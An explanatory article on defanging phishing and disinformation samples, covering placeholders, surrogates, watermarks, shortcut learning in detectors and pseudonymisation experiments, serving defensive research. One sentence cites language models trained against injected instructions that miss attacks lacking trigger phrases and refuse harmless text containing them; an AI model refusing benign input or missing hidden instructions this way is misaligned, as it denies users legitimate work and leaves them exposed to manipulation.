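# Defanging deceptive samples: do altered phishing, scam and disinformation examples still train detectors and teach people?

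## What it means to defang a deceptive sample

Phishing messages pose as legitimate ones to get a password, a payment or some other advantage from the reader. They mostly arrive by email. Phishing drew 193,407 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, more than any other crime, according to *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026). Scam texts and fabricated news stories exploit trust in much the same way. People who build filters against such material or teach others to recognise it work from examples. These examples are deceptive samples, whether they were written for the purpose or collected from real inboxes. Defanging a sample means altering it so that nobody can readily use it on a real victim.

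The need for samples is clearest for detectors, the software that classifies messages as deceptive or legitimate. In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Pizzi and colleagues (2025) explain that developers usually gather a representative collection of phishing and ordinary email, train a model on it, and test the model on different messages before deploying it. Teachers need samples too. Winokur and colleagues gave thirty people a short course on nine warning signs of phishing, with an example email for each.

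Good phishing samples are scarce because the messages arrive in private mailboxes, whose contents few people can publish. Pajola and colleagues read a hundred papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same few datasets, which contain mainly email from before 2010. For example, they reprint a 2005 message that offers a holiday and a Pentium PC.

Anyone who obtains fresh samples has to decide what to publish, because an unaltered sample can cause several unrelated kinds of harm. Its link may still work, and the name in its greeting may belong to a real person. Someone who sees a copy outside the classroom can mistake it for a genuine message, and a would-be fraudster can use the text as a template.

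### Where the word comes from

Working links are the oldest of these worries, and "defanging" originally meant disabling them. Security analysts constantly send each other the addresses of malicious sites, and mail programs turn those addresses into live links. An analyst who clicks one by accident may download malware, or reveal their employer or the investigation to the attacker. Some mail systems also fetch links automatically to scan or preview them. Analysts therefore write "[.]" for a dot and "hxxp" for "http", so that people can still read the address but software doesn't treat it as a link. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this in its malware report *MAR-10443863.r1.v1.CLEAR* (2023), where addresses begin "hxxp[:]//www[.]".

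*Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2026) proposes a fixed procedure for defanging URLs. The document is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress with no standing as an internet standard. The procedure puts square brackets around the opening "http" or "https", then around any @ sign before the site's name, then around every dot in that name. It leaves the rest of the address unchanged, except for any other addresses embedded in it. The result looks like `[https]://bad[.]example`. Grimminck discourages "hxxp" in new text because people have spelled it in too many ways for software to read reliably.

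The notation is deliberately reversible because the analyst who receives it needs the true address. That is enough for colleagues who only need protection from an accidental click, but it doesn't stop a reader who wants to misuse the sample, because removing the brackets takes seconds. Defanging a whole message also has to account for that reader, who may try to re-arm it, meaning turn the defanged sample back into a usable one.

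### One email, altered five ways

Take this message:

> Dear Helen Marsh, your parcel has reached our depot, but a delivery fee of £1.45 is unpaid. Please pay within 24 hours at tarnwick-parcels.example/pay, or we will return it to the sender. Tarnwick Parcels

Helen Marsh and Tarnwick Parcels are invented, and nobody can register an address ending in ".example" because that ending is reserved for documentation. To explain the alterations, we will treat the names and the address as real. We will also assume that the researcher who collected the email keeps a page of case notes with it, covering how the sender disguised the return address, what the payment page asked for and how the batch got past the filters.

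*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of phishing text written by large language models, divides a phishing message into parts that fit this example well: a pretext (a parcel firm is holding something), a requested action (pay), a persuasive cue (24 hours) and an "actionable artifact" (the link). The five alterations change different parts of the message.

A placeholder is an obviously artificial token put where a real detail stood:

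> Dear [NAME], your parcel has reached our depot, but a delivery fee of £1.45 is unpaid. Please pay within 24 hours at [LINK], or we will return it to the sender. Tarnwick Parcels

Replacing a web address with "[LINK]" leaves nothing to click, and replacing a name with "[NAME]" avoids exposing anyone. But "[LINK]" also removes the spelling of the address, where a filter or a careful reader would look for something wrong. Real victims also never receive messages containing these tokens. If the tokens appear only in the deceptive half of a collection, a detector can learn to look for brackets. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails in real use.

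The second alteration puts in a surrogate, an invented but natural-looking detail, here a fictional brand:

> Dear Helen Marsh, your parcel has reached our depot, but a delivery fee of £1.45 is unpaid. Please pay within 24 hours at fennick-post.example/pay, or we will return it to the sender. Fennick Post

Replacing the real company in a deceptive email with an invented one, such as Fennick Post, avoids publishing a ready-made imitation of a real firm. A stranger who has never heard of Fennick Post also has little reason to pay it. The link has to change too, so that it matches the new name. The text still reads well, but readers can no longer use what they know about the real company, including its true web address, to tell whether the address in the email is fake. A false news story would be altered in the same way, with an invented newspaper or politician.

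Winokur and colleagues ran into this difficulty with Nebulon, the fictitious company their whole dataset is built around. They discarded 23 of 169 candidate emails because their labels did not hold up, and one reason was that it was unclear who was inside Nebulon and who was outside. Readers of an invented company's mail have to work out which addresses belong to the company, which real employees would already know.

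A visible marker is a label that any reader can see:

> TRAINING EXAMPLE. Dear Helen Marsh, your parcel has reached our depot, but a delivery fee of £1.45 is unpaid. Please pay within 24 hours at tarnwick-parcels.example/pay, or we will return it to the sender. Tarnwick Parcels

A label guards against honest mistakes, such as a student forwarding the email or a colleague acting on it. It leaves the message unchanged, including the link. Because the label gives away the answer, a teacher who wants to quiz a class has to withhold it until afterwards.

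A watermark is a signal that software can detect and readers normally do not notice:

> Dear Helen Marsh, your parcel has arrived at our depot, but a delivery fee of £1.45 remains unpaid. Please pay within 24 hours at tarnwick-parcels.example/pay, or we will send it back. Tarnwick Parcels

Only a few word choices have changed. One kind of watermark is a pattern in such choices, though an email this short probably has too few of them to carry a reliable signal. Another kind hides extra characters in the text. Both are meant to help a filter block known samples or an investigator trace a copy to its source, but neither stops anyone from sending the message. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that phishers routinely hide text in their own emails to get past filters, in one case inserting the digits 33191 between the letters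 of a button. The researchers deleted hidden text before analysing the emails, and the same kind of cleaning could remove a watermark made of hidden characters.

The last alteration leaves the email exactly as it was and withholds the operational steps, the practical details of carrying out the deception:

> Case notes: withheld.

A reader can then study the lure without learning how to run the campaign. A detector that looks only at wording loses nothing, but one that relies on sender or delivery data may lose most of what it needs. Researchers sometimes publish some of these details. Park and colleagues withhold their raw emails, the live links and the attack procedures, but publish 2,539 cryptocurrency wallet addresses taken from the emails. That seems sensible, since the addresses help other researchers trace the money and are of little use to an imitator, who would not receive the payments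 sent to them.

Every version keeps the small fee and the 24-hour deadline, because without them the sample would not show how the message persuades. They are also the easiest part for an imitator to copy.

### Training, testing and teaching

The harm an alteration does depends on whether the sample is used to train a detector or to test it. In training, the model sees many samples and learns any feature that separates the deceptive ones from the rest, whether or not that feature was intended. In testing, the detector is already trained, and the samples represent the mail it will receive later. A badly altered test sample doesn't harm the detector, but it misleads the owner about how well the detector works.

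A person learning to spot phishing sees far fewer examples than a detector does, but brings much more background knowledge to each. If a teacher explains that "[LINK]" stands for a web address, the learner will still understand the message, but can't practise inspecting an address that has been removed. Three of the nine warning signs that Winokur and colleagues taught depend wholly or partly on reading an address: misspelled addresses, "http" in place of the more secure "https", and a mismatch between the sender and the link.

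Winokur and colleagues adapted earlier phishing examples for that course, then tested the participants on the 146 Nebulon emails, which the course had not used. Participants sorted 82.1% of the emails correctly, with 88.8% accuracy on the legitimate ones and 74.7% on the phishing. The researchers also trained and tested classifiers on the set. These results don't isolate the effect of the fictional brand, because the study has no matching emails that name a real company. ChatGPT also drafted the messages under human supervision, so any effect of the invented firm is mixed with the effect of machine writing.

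### How to read a detector's score

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, 50 of them deceptive. A detector raises 60 alarms, and 40 are right. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 40/60, or about 0.67. Its recall, the share of deceptive messages it catches, is 40/50, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

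F1 runs from 0 to 1 and, as a harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05. Its F1 would be about 0.10, while an ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.53. Accuracy can mislead in the opposite case, because software that never flagged anything would still be right about 95% of these messages.

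The Nebulon emails provide a real example of high precision with low recall. Using the text alone, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had an average precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.55, for an F1 of 0.66. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.955 on the same text. Both classifiers were trained and tested within one small collection, so their scores are not forecasts of performance on people's actual mail.

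F1 also depends on the share of deceptive messages in the test set. If the imaginary detector above had the same rates of hits and false alarms on a test set that was half deceptive and half legitimate, its F1 would rise from 0.73 to about 0.88.

### What "realistic" can mean

Researchers often defend an altered or invented sample as realistic, and the word covers at least three different properties.

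Sometimes it means that the text reads naturally, as the Fennick Post email does and the one with brackets does not quite. This is a weak test on its own. Chen and colleagues warn against treating fluent phishing text as evidence that the phishing would work, since few studies measure whether anyone clicks, pays or gives up a password.

It can also mean that the sample includes technical details such as full web addresses, attachment names and the sender's domain. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) points out that some older email datasets lack these. Emails without web addresses are of no use to a detector that examines links, even if their wording is entirely genuine.

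The third meaning is that the whole collection resembles what arrives in real inboxes, which cannot be checked on any single message. The best comparison is Park and colleagues' corpus of 2.9 million distinct phishing emails, reported between June 2025 and June 2026 through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. The figures describe what its members reported, which may differ from phishing at large. In that corpus, 73.0% of emails ask the reader to open a link and 63.5% impersonate a company, so the Tarnwick email is typical in both respects. Its topic is less typical, since only 2.3% of the emails are about shipping. A course made up of parcel emails would miss the 13.6% that steer people to a phone number or a messaging service, and the emails that make their request in an attached PDF. The age of a collection also matters, because phishing changes. In an older public archive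 that Park and colleagues used for comparison, the share of fake invoices asking for a phone call or other offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025.

An alteration can spoil one of these properties and spare the others. Putting "[LINK]" into every email of a collection destroys the technical detail, but readers can still count how many emails concern parcels or ask for a click. Replacing real brands with fictional ones like Fennick Post can leave each message readable, with a complete, plausible address, but the collection no longer shows which real companies are impersonated or how often. In the corpus of Park and colleagues, PayPal alone accounts for 8.2% of the emails that impersonate a company, and the hundred most imitated companies account for 43.8%.

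## How alterations change what a detector learns, in theory

Altering a sample can remove evidence a detector could use (lost signal) and introduce a shortcut, such as [LINK] in the parcel email. It can also make the training messages differ from the mail the detector later classifies (distribution shift). A single placeholder can have all three effects, and a very simple classifier is enough to show how.

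### A placeholder in a naive Bayes classifier

Naive Bayes is an old way of sorting text, and a very popular one in commercial and open-source spam filters, according to *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*. It treats each token (a word, or a symbol such as [LINK]) as a separate piece of evidence. During training it counts how often each token turns up in phishing and in legitimate mail. To judge a new message, it starts from the odds that any message is phishing and adds a fixed amount for every token:

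log-odds of phishing = ln(P(phishing) / P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(tᵢ | phishing) / P(tᵢ | legitimate))

Here tᵢ records only whether token i is present or absent. A total above zero means phishing is more likely than not. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that tokens occur independently of one another within each class.

Suppose a researcher defangs a collection of emails, and [LINK] then appears in 90% of the phishing emails and 5% of the legitimate ones. If a message contains [LINK], the classifier adds ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of phishing by 18. If it doesn't, the classifier adds ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, which divides the odds by 9.5. Real phishing never contains [LINK], so the classifier divides the odds by 9.5 for every real attack.

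If the two classes are equally common in training and the rest of the wording in the Tarnwick parcel email adds 1.5 to its score, that wording alone would put the probability of phishing at 82%. The defanged copy scores 1.5 + 2.89 = 4.39, a probability of 99%, so the detector flags it even though it is harmless. The original, with its working link, scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, a probability of 32%, so the detector lets the dangerous email through.

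This would not show up in a test on messages altered in the same way. On a test set that was half phishing and half legitimate, a rule that looked only for [LINK] would have a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.92, but its recall on real phishing would be zero.

The deduction depends on the version of naive Bayes. McCallum and Nigam's *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* distinguishes the Bernoulli model used here, which records whether a word occurs, from the multinomial model, which counts how often it occurs. According to Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model*, only the Bernoulli model treats a missing token as evidence. A multinomial filter trained on the same emails would not make the deduction, but it would still lack the boost that raised its test score.

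Naive Bayes estimates each token's weight separately, so [LINK] doesn't affect what it learns about "unpaid" or "24 hours". A neural network instead adjusts all its weights together to reduce its errors on the training examples. If [LINK] is already enough to classify most of them correctly, the network has few errors left from which to learn about the wording, and the damage could be worse than the arithmetic above suggests.

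### Shortcuts beyond this example

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. They also describe a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model predicted reasonably well until it was given scans from new hospitals.

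Networks learn shortcuts partly because of how people train them. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They add that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows. A detector trained on a million phishing emails containing [LINK] would learn to rely on that placeholder, just as it would with a thousand.

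Security researchers usually call the underlying pattern a spurious correlation. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed thirty papers from leading conferences and found spurious correlations clearly present in 20% of them. They could not tell for some of the others, because nobody had tried to explain the model's decisions. They also combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and the address play.google.com became one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play as well, one classifier's recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, because its earlier score had partly measured where an app came from. The same problem can arise in a defanged collection if an editor has altered only the phishing examples.

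A detector can also learn shortcuts from data that nobody has altered. For *Phishing Detection through Email Embeddings* (2020), researchers wrote twelve legitimate emails whose links all began with "https" and twelve phishing emails whose links did not. A detector trained on those emails could tell the two groups apart by the links alone. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) reports accuracy between 99.9% and 100% for three phishing classifiers on 3,000 test samples, and the researchers suspected that artefacts in the data had helped. Altered collections therefore need to be compared with their unaltered originals to determine whether the alteration created a shortcut or the collection already had one.

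For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) defines an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* if P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data. In the naive Bayes example, P(phishing) is 0.50 and P(phishing | [LINK]) is 0.95. The formula alone cannot separate shortcuts from genuine evidence, since a misspelled bank address also raises the probability of phishing. Somebody has to judge whether the attribute will still predict the label in real use. *UNMASK* also notes that a trained model may use only some of the artefacts available to it. A one-sided placeholder therefore makes a shortcut possible, but researchers still have to check whether a given model uses it.

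One easy check on a dataset is to train a deliberately crude classifier and see whether it does suspiciously well. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that a classifier given only word counts, with no information about what the code did, scored highly at finding vulnerable software. The equivalent for a defanged collection would be a classifier given only the tokens the editor introduced, and a high score would suggest a problem with the data.

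Shortcuts cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this in language models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. The attack examples often contained certain trigger phrases, so the models missed attacks without those phrases and refused when harmless text contained them. Similarly, the naive Bayes filter would flag a colleague's newsletter if the [LINK] in its template had not been filled in.

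### Treating both classes alike

The obvious fix is to put [LINK] into the legitimate emails too, as the organisers of a 2018 shared task on phishing did. If the token then appears in 80% of each class, its presence adds ln(0.80/0.80) = 0 and its absence adds ln(0.20/0.20) = 0. This removes the shortcut, but the detector can no longer learn anything from the addresses.

Replacing links with [LINK] in both classes doesn't guarantee that the token will be equally common in both. Suppose 90% of the phishing emails originally had links, but only 60% of the legitimate ones did. After the replacement, the presence of [LINK] adds ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 to an email's phishing score, and its absence adds ln(0.10/0.40) = −1.39. These weights reflect a real difference, because phishing emails in this collection do contain links more often. But incoming mail contains actual addresses, so the detector counts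 [LINK] as absent and subtracts 1.39 from the score of every message that has a link, instead of adding 0.41.

Applying the same replacement to incoming mail removes this shift. The detector in *Catching the Phish* (2019) does roughly this, replacing web addresses with a special token as it splits up an email's text. [LINK] then means that the email contains a link, both in training and in use. However, the detector also discards the real address from every message it classifies.

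An experiment by Arp and colleagues on a different task suggests that a mismatch between training and test data can reduce accuracy far more than the missing information does. They studied software that identifies programmers by their coding style, using competition entries in which many people had pasted personal templates of unused code. When they deleted the unused code from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the software, accuracy was 6% to 7% below the original level. Phishing addresses may carry more useful information than unused code does, so the 6% to 7% figure should not be used to predict the loss from defanging email.

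Their study of a program that looks for security flaws in source code is less reassuring. The program's designers had replaced numbers in every code snippet with generic tokens such as INT0 and INT1. This sometimes made it impossible to tell whether data would fit into the memory set aside for it, which was what the program was meant to determine. Even a rule applied evenly to all samples can also leave a pattern that differs between the classes. INT1 was among the ten most influential tokens in 70.8% of the snippets, and Arp and colleagues concluded that the program relied on combinations of artefacts.

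Removing the web address from a phishing sample deprives a detector of more information when the address is a strong signal of phishing. In *PhishDef*, Le, Markopoulou and Faloutsos (2010) separated malicious from harmless web addresses using only the text of the address, including its length, words, dots and hyphens. They reached 96% to 98% accuracy, about 1% less than when they added registration and network records. The result is old and probably overstates how well the method works. The harmless addresses came from two web directories, which tend to list the front pages of sites. Front pages usually have short addresses, so the detector may have used length as a shortcut. Still, in *PhreshPhish*, a large collection of phishing websites, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) also describe web addresses as a strong signal.

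A link's address can carry several kinds of evidence. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) gives the example of very-trusted-page.com, which an attacker could register to pass for trusted-page.com. *EPhishCADE* (2025) describes a system that uses shared domains and fragments of addresses to group phishing emails into campaigns. Replacing every address with [LINK] makes those comparisons impossible. A researcher could preserve some of the evidence by replacing each address with a description of its properties, such as its length and whether it matches the sender's domain.

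A surrogate name such as Fennick Post becomes a shortcut, just as [LINK] did, if it appears only in phishing emails. Using many invented names in both classes avoids this, but the reserved ending ".example" would still be a giveaway if only the phishing emails had it. A developer can delete a visible marker before training, while a watermark found only in the phishing class could become a shortcut that nobody notices.

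### Detectors that check the brand

Some detectors don't learn from phishing samples in this way. Dalton and colleagues distinguish direct detection, where a model learns to classify web pages as phishing or benign, from detection based on the target brand, which needs a list of brands and their genuine addresses but no phishing pages to train on.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPhish*, state the rule formally. The detector examines a page's logo or text and tries to match it to a brand *b* on its list. It then gives one of two verdicts:

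- phishing, if it finds a brand *b* and the page's domain is not among the genuine domains of *b*;
- benign, in every other case.

This rule is appealing because phishers can rewrite a page as often as they like but normally cannot host it on the real company's domain. Li and colleagues therefore expect detectors that use it to cope relatively well with distribution shift.

Suppose Tarnwick Parcels is on the list with the genuine domain tarnwick.example. The email links to a page with the Tarnwick logo at tarnwick-parcels.example. The detector recognises the brand, finds that the domain is not on the list and reports phishing. If an editor changes the brand to Fennick Post in both the email and the page, the detector finds no matching brand. The page then falls under "every other case" and is classified as benign, even if it bluntly demands a password. *PhishAgent* (2024) describes a detector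 with the same weakness. It reports phishing only if the brand appears in an online or offline knowledge base, and it immediately treats a page with no identifiable brand as benign.

Real brands missing from the list cause the same failure. Li and colleagues tested a detector called Phishpedia on 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 benign ones. Its recall was 40.16% with its original list of 277 brands and 72.80% with their list of about 20,000, while precision barely changed. The longer list also held more versions of each logo, so the number of brands does not explain the whole gain. Someone can add a missing real brand to the list, but an invented brand has no genuine address to look up.

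An editor could invent an official domain for Fennick Post, such as fennick.example, and add it to the detector's list so that the comparison works again. Such a test would show whether the detector compares addresses correctly, but not whether its list covers the companies that phishers imitate. The editor would also have to preserve the original kind of mismatch. If the phishing page was on a domain unrelated to Tarnwick, a replacement domain containing "fennick" would make the fake look more consistent than it was. That matters for detectors like the one in *Know Your Phish* (2015), which has no brand list and checks, among other things, whether the terms on a page agree with those in its address.

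Language models can also draw on remembered facts about companies. *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) reports that GPT-4 compared an email's sender address and links with the genuine domains of the brand named in the email. But this memory is patchy. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude models on 36 heavily phished brands. The best model could list fifty domains for a brand from memory with an average precision of 0.82. When asked whether a domain belonged to a brand, the models mostly answered no, and none had an average F1 above 0.37 without outside tools. With access to domain registration records, the best result rose to 0.87.

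These results suggest that a language model might flag the Fennick Post email only because it tends to answer no, in which case it would probably reject the company's invented official domain too. Registration records would not help, since the company does not appear in them. Mashood and Nabeel also saw models make up plausible domains for real brands with few public ones, so a model might instead make up a domain for Fennick Post and compare the link with that. Newer models may recall more facts about real companies, but that would not help with an invented one.

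### Detectors that read only the wording

Changing the brand should barely affect a detector that reads only the persuasive text. *PhishDebate* (2025) uses several language-model agents to examine the same web page. One agent receives only the visible text and checks it for urgency, emotional manipulation and requests for sensitive information. Another compares the page's claimed identity with its address. The Fennick Post version would keep nearly all of the first agent's evidence but remove most of what the second needs.

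The qualifier "nearly all" is needed because a company's name is part of the persuasion. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) found appeals to authority in 116 of 200 phishing emails. Some were commands, which remain intact when the name is changed, while others relied on well-known organisations. An email from an unknown postal company carries less authority than one from a famous bank, and a detector might respond to the difference.

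Wording alone can catch some attacks. In *ChatSpamDetector*, GPT-4 used signs of social engineering to recognise 124 phishing emails that impersonated no brand. But a genuine parcel company also writes to customers about unpaid fees, sometimes with a deadline, and the text of the Tarnwick email could be entirely honest if the link led to the right place. A wording-only detector is robust to defanging partly because it never used the evidence that would settle such cases, such as where the link leads.

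### Predictions

The table shows what this reasoning predicts for three kinds of detector. The first two learn from labelled messages, and the third uses a brand list.

| Alteration | Reads only wording | Also reads addresses | Compares brand with address |
|---|---|---|---|
| [LINK] in phishing emails only | High test score, many real attacks missed | The same, with address evidence lost as well | No address to compare |
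| [LINK] in both classes and in incoming mail | Little change | Falls towards the wording-only level | Cannot work |
| Varied fictional brands in both classes | Little change | Depends on how lifelike the invented addresses are | Calls phishing benign unless its list includes the invented firms |
| Visible marker on phishing emails only | Learns the marker unless somebody deletes it | The same | Little change |
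| Case notes withheld | No change | No change for links, a loss if it also uses delivery data | No change |

The arithmetic shows that these effects are possible, and experiments by Arp and colleagues found similar ones in other security tasks. Neither isolates the effect of defanging on phishing detectors. To do that, researchers would need to train the same model separately on altered and unaltered versions of the same emails, then test each trained version on untouched real mail. If one-sided placeholders create a shortcut, the model trained on them should do very well on altered test emails and much worse on real ones. Altering both classes should shrink that gap, and altering incoming mail as well should nearly close it. If a model trained on one-sided placeholders caught real phishing as well as one trained on the originals, the shortcut would be less of a danger than the naive Bayes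 example implies, at least for that model.

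## Experiments on replacing names and other details in training text

Privacy researchers have run experiments close to the one just described, though rarely on phishing. Hospitals, courts and companies hold text that would be useful for training models but contains real people's names. They replace the names before sharing the text, and researchers train one model on the original and another on the altered version to see how the replacement affects performance. Everything except the replaced details stays the same, so a difference in score comes from the replacement or from chance variation between training runs.

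This work is called de-identification or pseudonymisation, and it involves the same choice between placeholders and surrogates. Placeholders like [PERSON] rarely appear in ordinary training text, so they are unfamiliar to a model trained on it. Surrogates avoid that problem and also help hide any real name the editor missed, because readers cannot easily tell it from the invented ones. But a surrogate introduces a specific false statement, which can conflict with the rest of the text.

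### Retraining on altered text

Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, altered the training data for summarising news (about 287,000 articles) and sorting film reviews by sentiment (25,000 reviews). They used software to find the names of people, places and organisations. In one version of the data, they replaced the names with numbered placeholders such as PERSON_1. In another, they used real names from the Wikidata database that matched the originals on details such as gender and language of origin.

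The review classifier's F1 fell only slightly, from 0.884 with the original training text to 0.877 with placeholders and 0.881 with surrogates. The summaries lost more. Yermilov and colleagues scored them with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score fell from 42.8 to 41.6 with placeholders and 41.9 with surrogates. Those figures come from using spaCy, a popular program, to find the names. With FLAIR, a more thorough program, the summary scores were 39.1 and 40.3 respectively. In a separate test, spaCy missed about 27% of names and FLAIR about 10%, so spaCy did less damage to the summaries but left more real names in the text.

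Yermilov and colleagues' explanation is that sentiment depends mostly on emotive words, while a summary has to keep track of who did what. A phishing detector that uses only the wording of a message is like the review classifier. One that compares the claimed sender with the address is more like the summariser, because it depends on how the names in a message relate to each other. However, the paper gives a single score for each method, does not indicate how much scores vary between runs, and does not make clear whether the test texts were altered too.

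In the same paper, Yermilov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell altered news articles from originals. It reached an F1 of at least 0.97 against methods that swapped names directly. Natural-looking names still left traces, presumably because they no longer fitted their context, as in "President John Smith". The F1 dropped to 0.75 when language models chose the replacements. If only the deceptive half of a collection contains surrogates, a detector could therefore learn to spot the surrogates instead of the deception, although a short parcel email with one invented company would offer fewer traces than a news article.

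### A harder test on extremist posts

Film reviews are an easy test because names matter little in them. In *Cloaked Classifiers*, Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) used online posts about radicalisation, where a username or link can be a clue. Their model rated how strongly a post called for action on a five-level scale. They trained it separately on 1,735 English posts and 1,888 French posts, and compared four automatic replacement methods with surrogates that human editors had invented one by one.

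Riabi and colleagues tested each model both on posts altered in the same way and on the untouched originals, which makes their design unusually close to what a developer of phishing detectors needs. The table gives macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five levels, over five training runs.

| Training text | English test, altered the same way | English test, original | French test, original |
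|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Details deleted | 0.621 | 0.608 | 0.668 |
| One placeholder for everything | 0.650 | 0.638 | 0.664 |
| One placeholder per category | 0.623 | 0.599 | 0.623 |
| Numbered placeholder per detail | 0.656 | 0.635 | 0.661 |
| Hand-made surrogates | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.640 |

In English, the model trained on surrogates did as well on original posts as the model trained on originals. Using category placeholders, such as "username" for every username, lowered the score by almost 0.05. They also came last in French, but the scores of the altered French versions varied by 0.04 to 0.08 between runs, so most of that ranking could be noise. The French training set also had fewer details to replace, 485 against 1,143 in the English one. Oddly, placeholders that name the category did worse than placeholders that reveal nothing, and Riabi and colleagues do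 not explain why. I would not base a rule on this result, since there were only 484 English test posts.

Every English model trained on altered posts scored slightly lower on original posts than on posts altered the same way as its training data. The gaps run from 0.007 for surrogates to 0.024 for category placeholders, much smaller than the drop in the naive Bayes example. The theory predicts small gaps here because the editors replaced details wherever they occurred, at all five levels, so no placeholder became a near-perfect clue to the correct label. The results therefore support altering all classes in the same way. The experiments didn't test altering only the deceptive messages.

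The surrogates also worked well partly because the editors carefully kept the useful information. They left the names of public figures and most organisations unchanged, and imitated the length, sound and cultural associations of the names they replaced. In an invented example from Riabi and colleagues, "@ProudBoys-Massachusetts-admin" becomes "@Proud_Boys_MA_main", which hides the account but still identifies the group. The equivalent for a phishing email would be to replace Helen Marsh's name and keep the parcel company's. An editor who also removes the company's name may not get the same result.

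Older studies disagree about how much replacing details harms model performance. According to Riabi and colleagues, Lampoltshammer and colleagues found in 2019 that even small changes could significantly affect sentiment analysis of tweets, whereas Vakili and colleagues found no significant change on clinical text in 2022. This may be because tweets are short and leave a model less text to use when a detail is removed.

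### Separating mismatch from lost information

Harel, Elboher and Pinter (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation*, used a much cruder alteration to measure how much of the loss in performance comes from missing information and how much from a mismatch between training and test text. They randomly paired the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary, then replaced one member of each pair with the other wherever it appeared. This changed about half of every text.

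On film reviews from the IMDb website, accuracy was 95% with plain text. It fell to 75% when only the test reviews were altered, but to 90% when the training reviews were altered too. So 15 of the 20 lost points came from the mismatch between training and test text, and only 5 from the missing information. On a set of shorter texts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 75%, and altering the training texts too brought it back only to 85%. Short texts contain less repetition, which is a reason to expect a larger permanent loss of accuracy on a two-sentence scam text than on a long email.

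Defanging alters the training samples and leaves the incoming mail unchanged, whereas this experiment did the reverse. Its main finding, that matching the training and test text recovers much of the loss, agrees with what Arp and colleagues found for programmers' coding style. A gentler scheme that changed only 6% of the IMDb text lowered the score by one or two points, but this result transfers less well to phishing. The link in a phishing email may be a single item among forty words and still carry much of the evidence, so the share of text altered is a poor guide to how much performance will drop.

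### Why placeholders and surrogates change places

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, compared the two forms most directly. They used German cardiology letters, court judgments, a mixed collection that includes news, and Enron emails. Software detected the identifiers, and the researchers replaced the same passages with surrogates in one copy and with placeholders such as [PERSON] in another. They ran existing models on all the versions without retraining them, so the experiment measures how altered text affects a fixed model, as when someone tests a finished detector on defanged samples.

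One of these models was a named-entity recogniser, which marks the names in a text. Maier and colleagues compared the names it marked in the original medical letters with those it marked in each altered copy, and expressed the agreement as an F1 score. Agreement was 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders. The placeholder score is low mostly because the recogniser never marks [PERSON] as a name, so every replaced name counts as a disagreement. Retraining could push the score to the other extreme, because a recogniser trained to treat [PERSON] as a name could find names just by spotting the placeholder. Riabi and colleagues chose not to compare automatic replacements on this task partly for that reason.

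The order reversed for a model that classified passages by document section. It scored 0.749 with the originals, and lost 0.072 with surrogates and 0.038 with placeholders. Maier and colleagues did not test why. A likely reason is that the recogniser labels each name separately, so it needs something that looks like a name in each position, while a section classifier combines clues from the whole passage. [PERSON] removes one clue and leaves the others intact, but a surrogate replaces that clue with a specific and possibly misleading one.

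Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They gave a language model a passage with one marked person and asked it to choose the right name from ten candidates. It was right 99.5% of the time on original court judgments and 34% of the time with placeholders, probably because it had memorized the published cases. With surrogates it was right 11% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the wrong name made it less likely to use what it had memorized.

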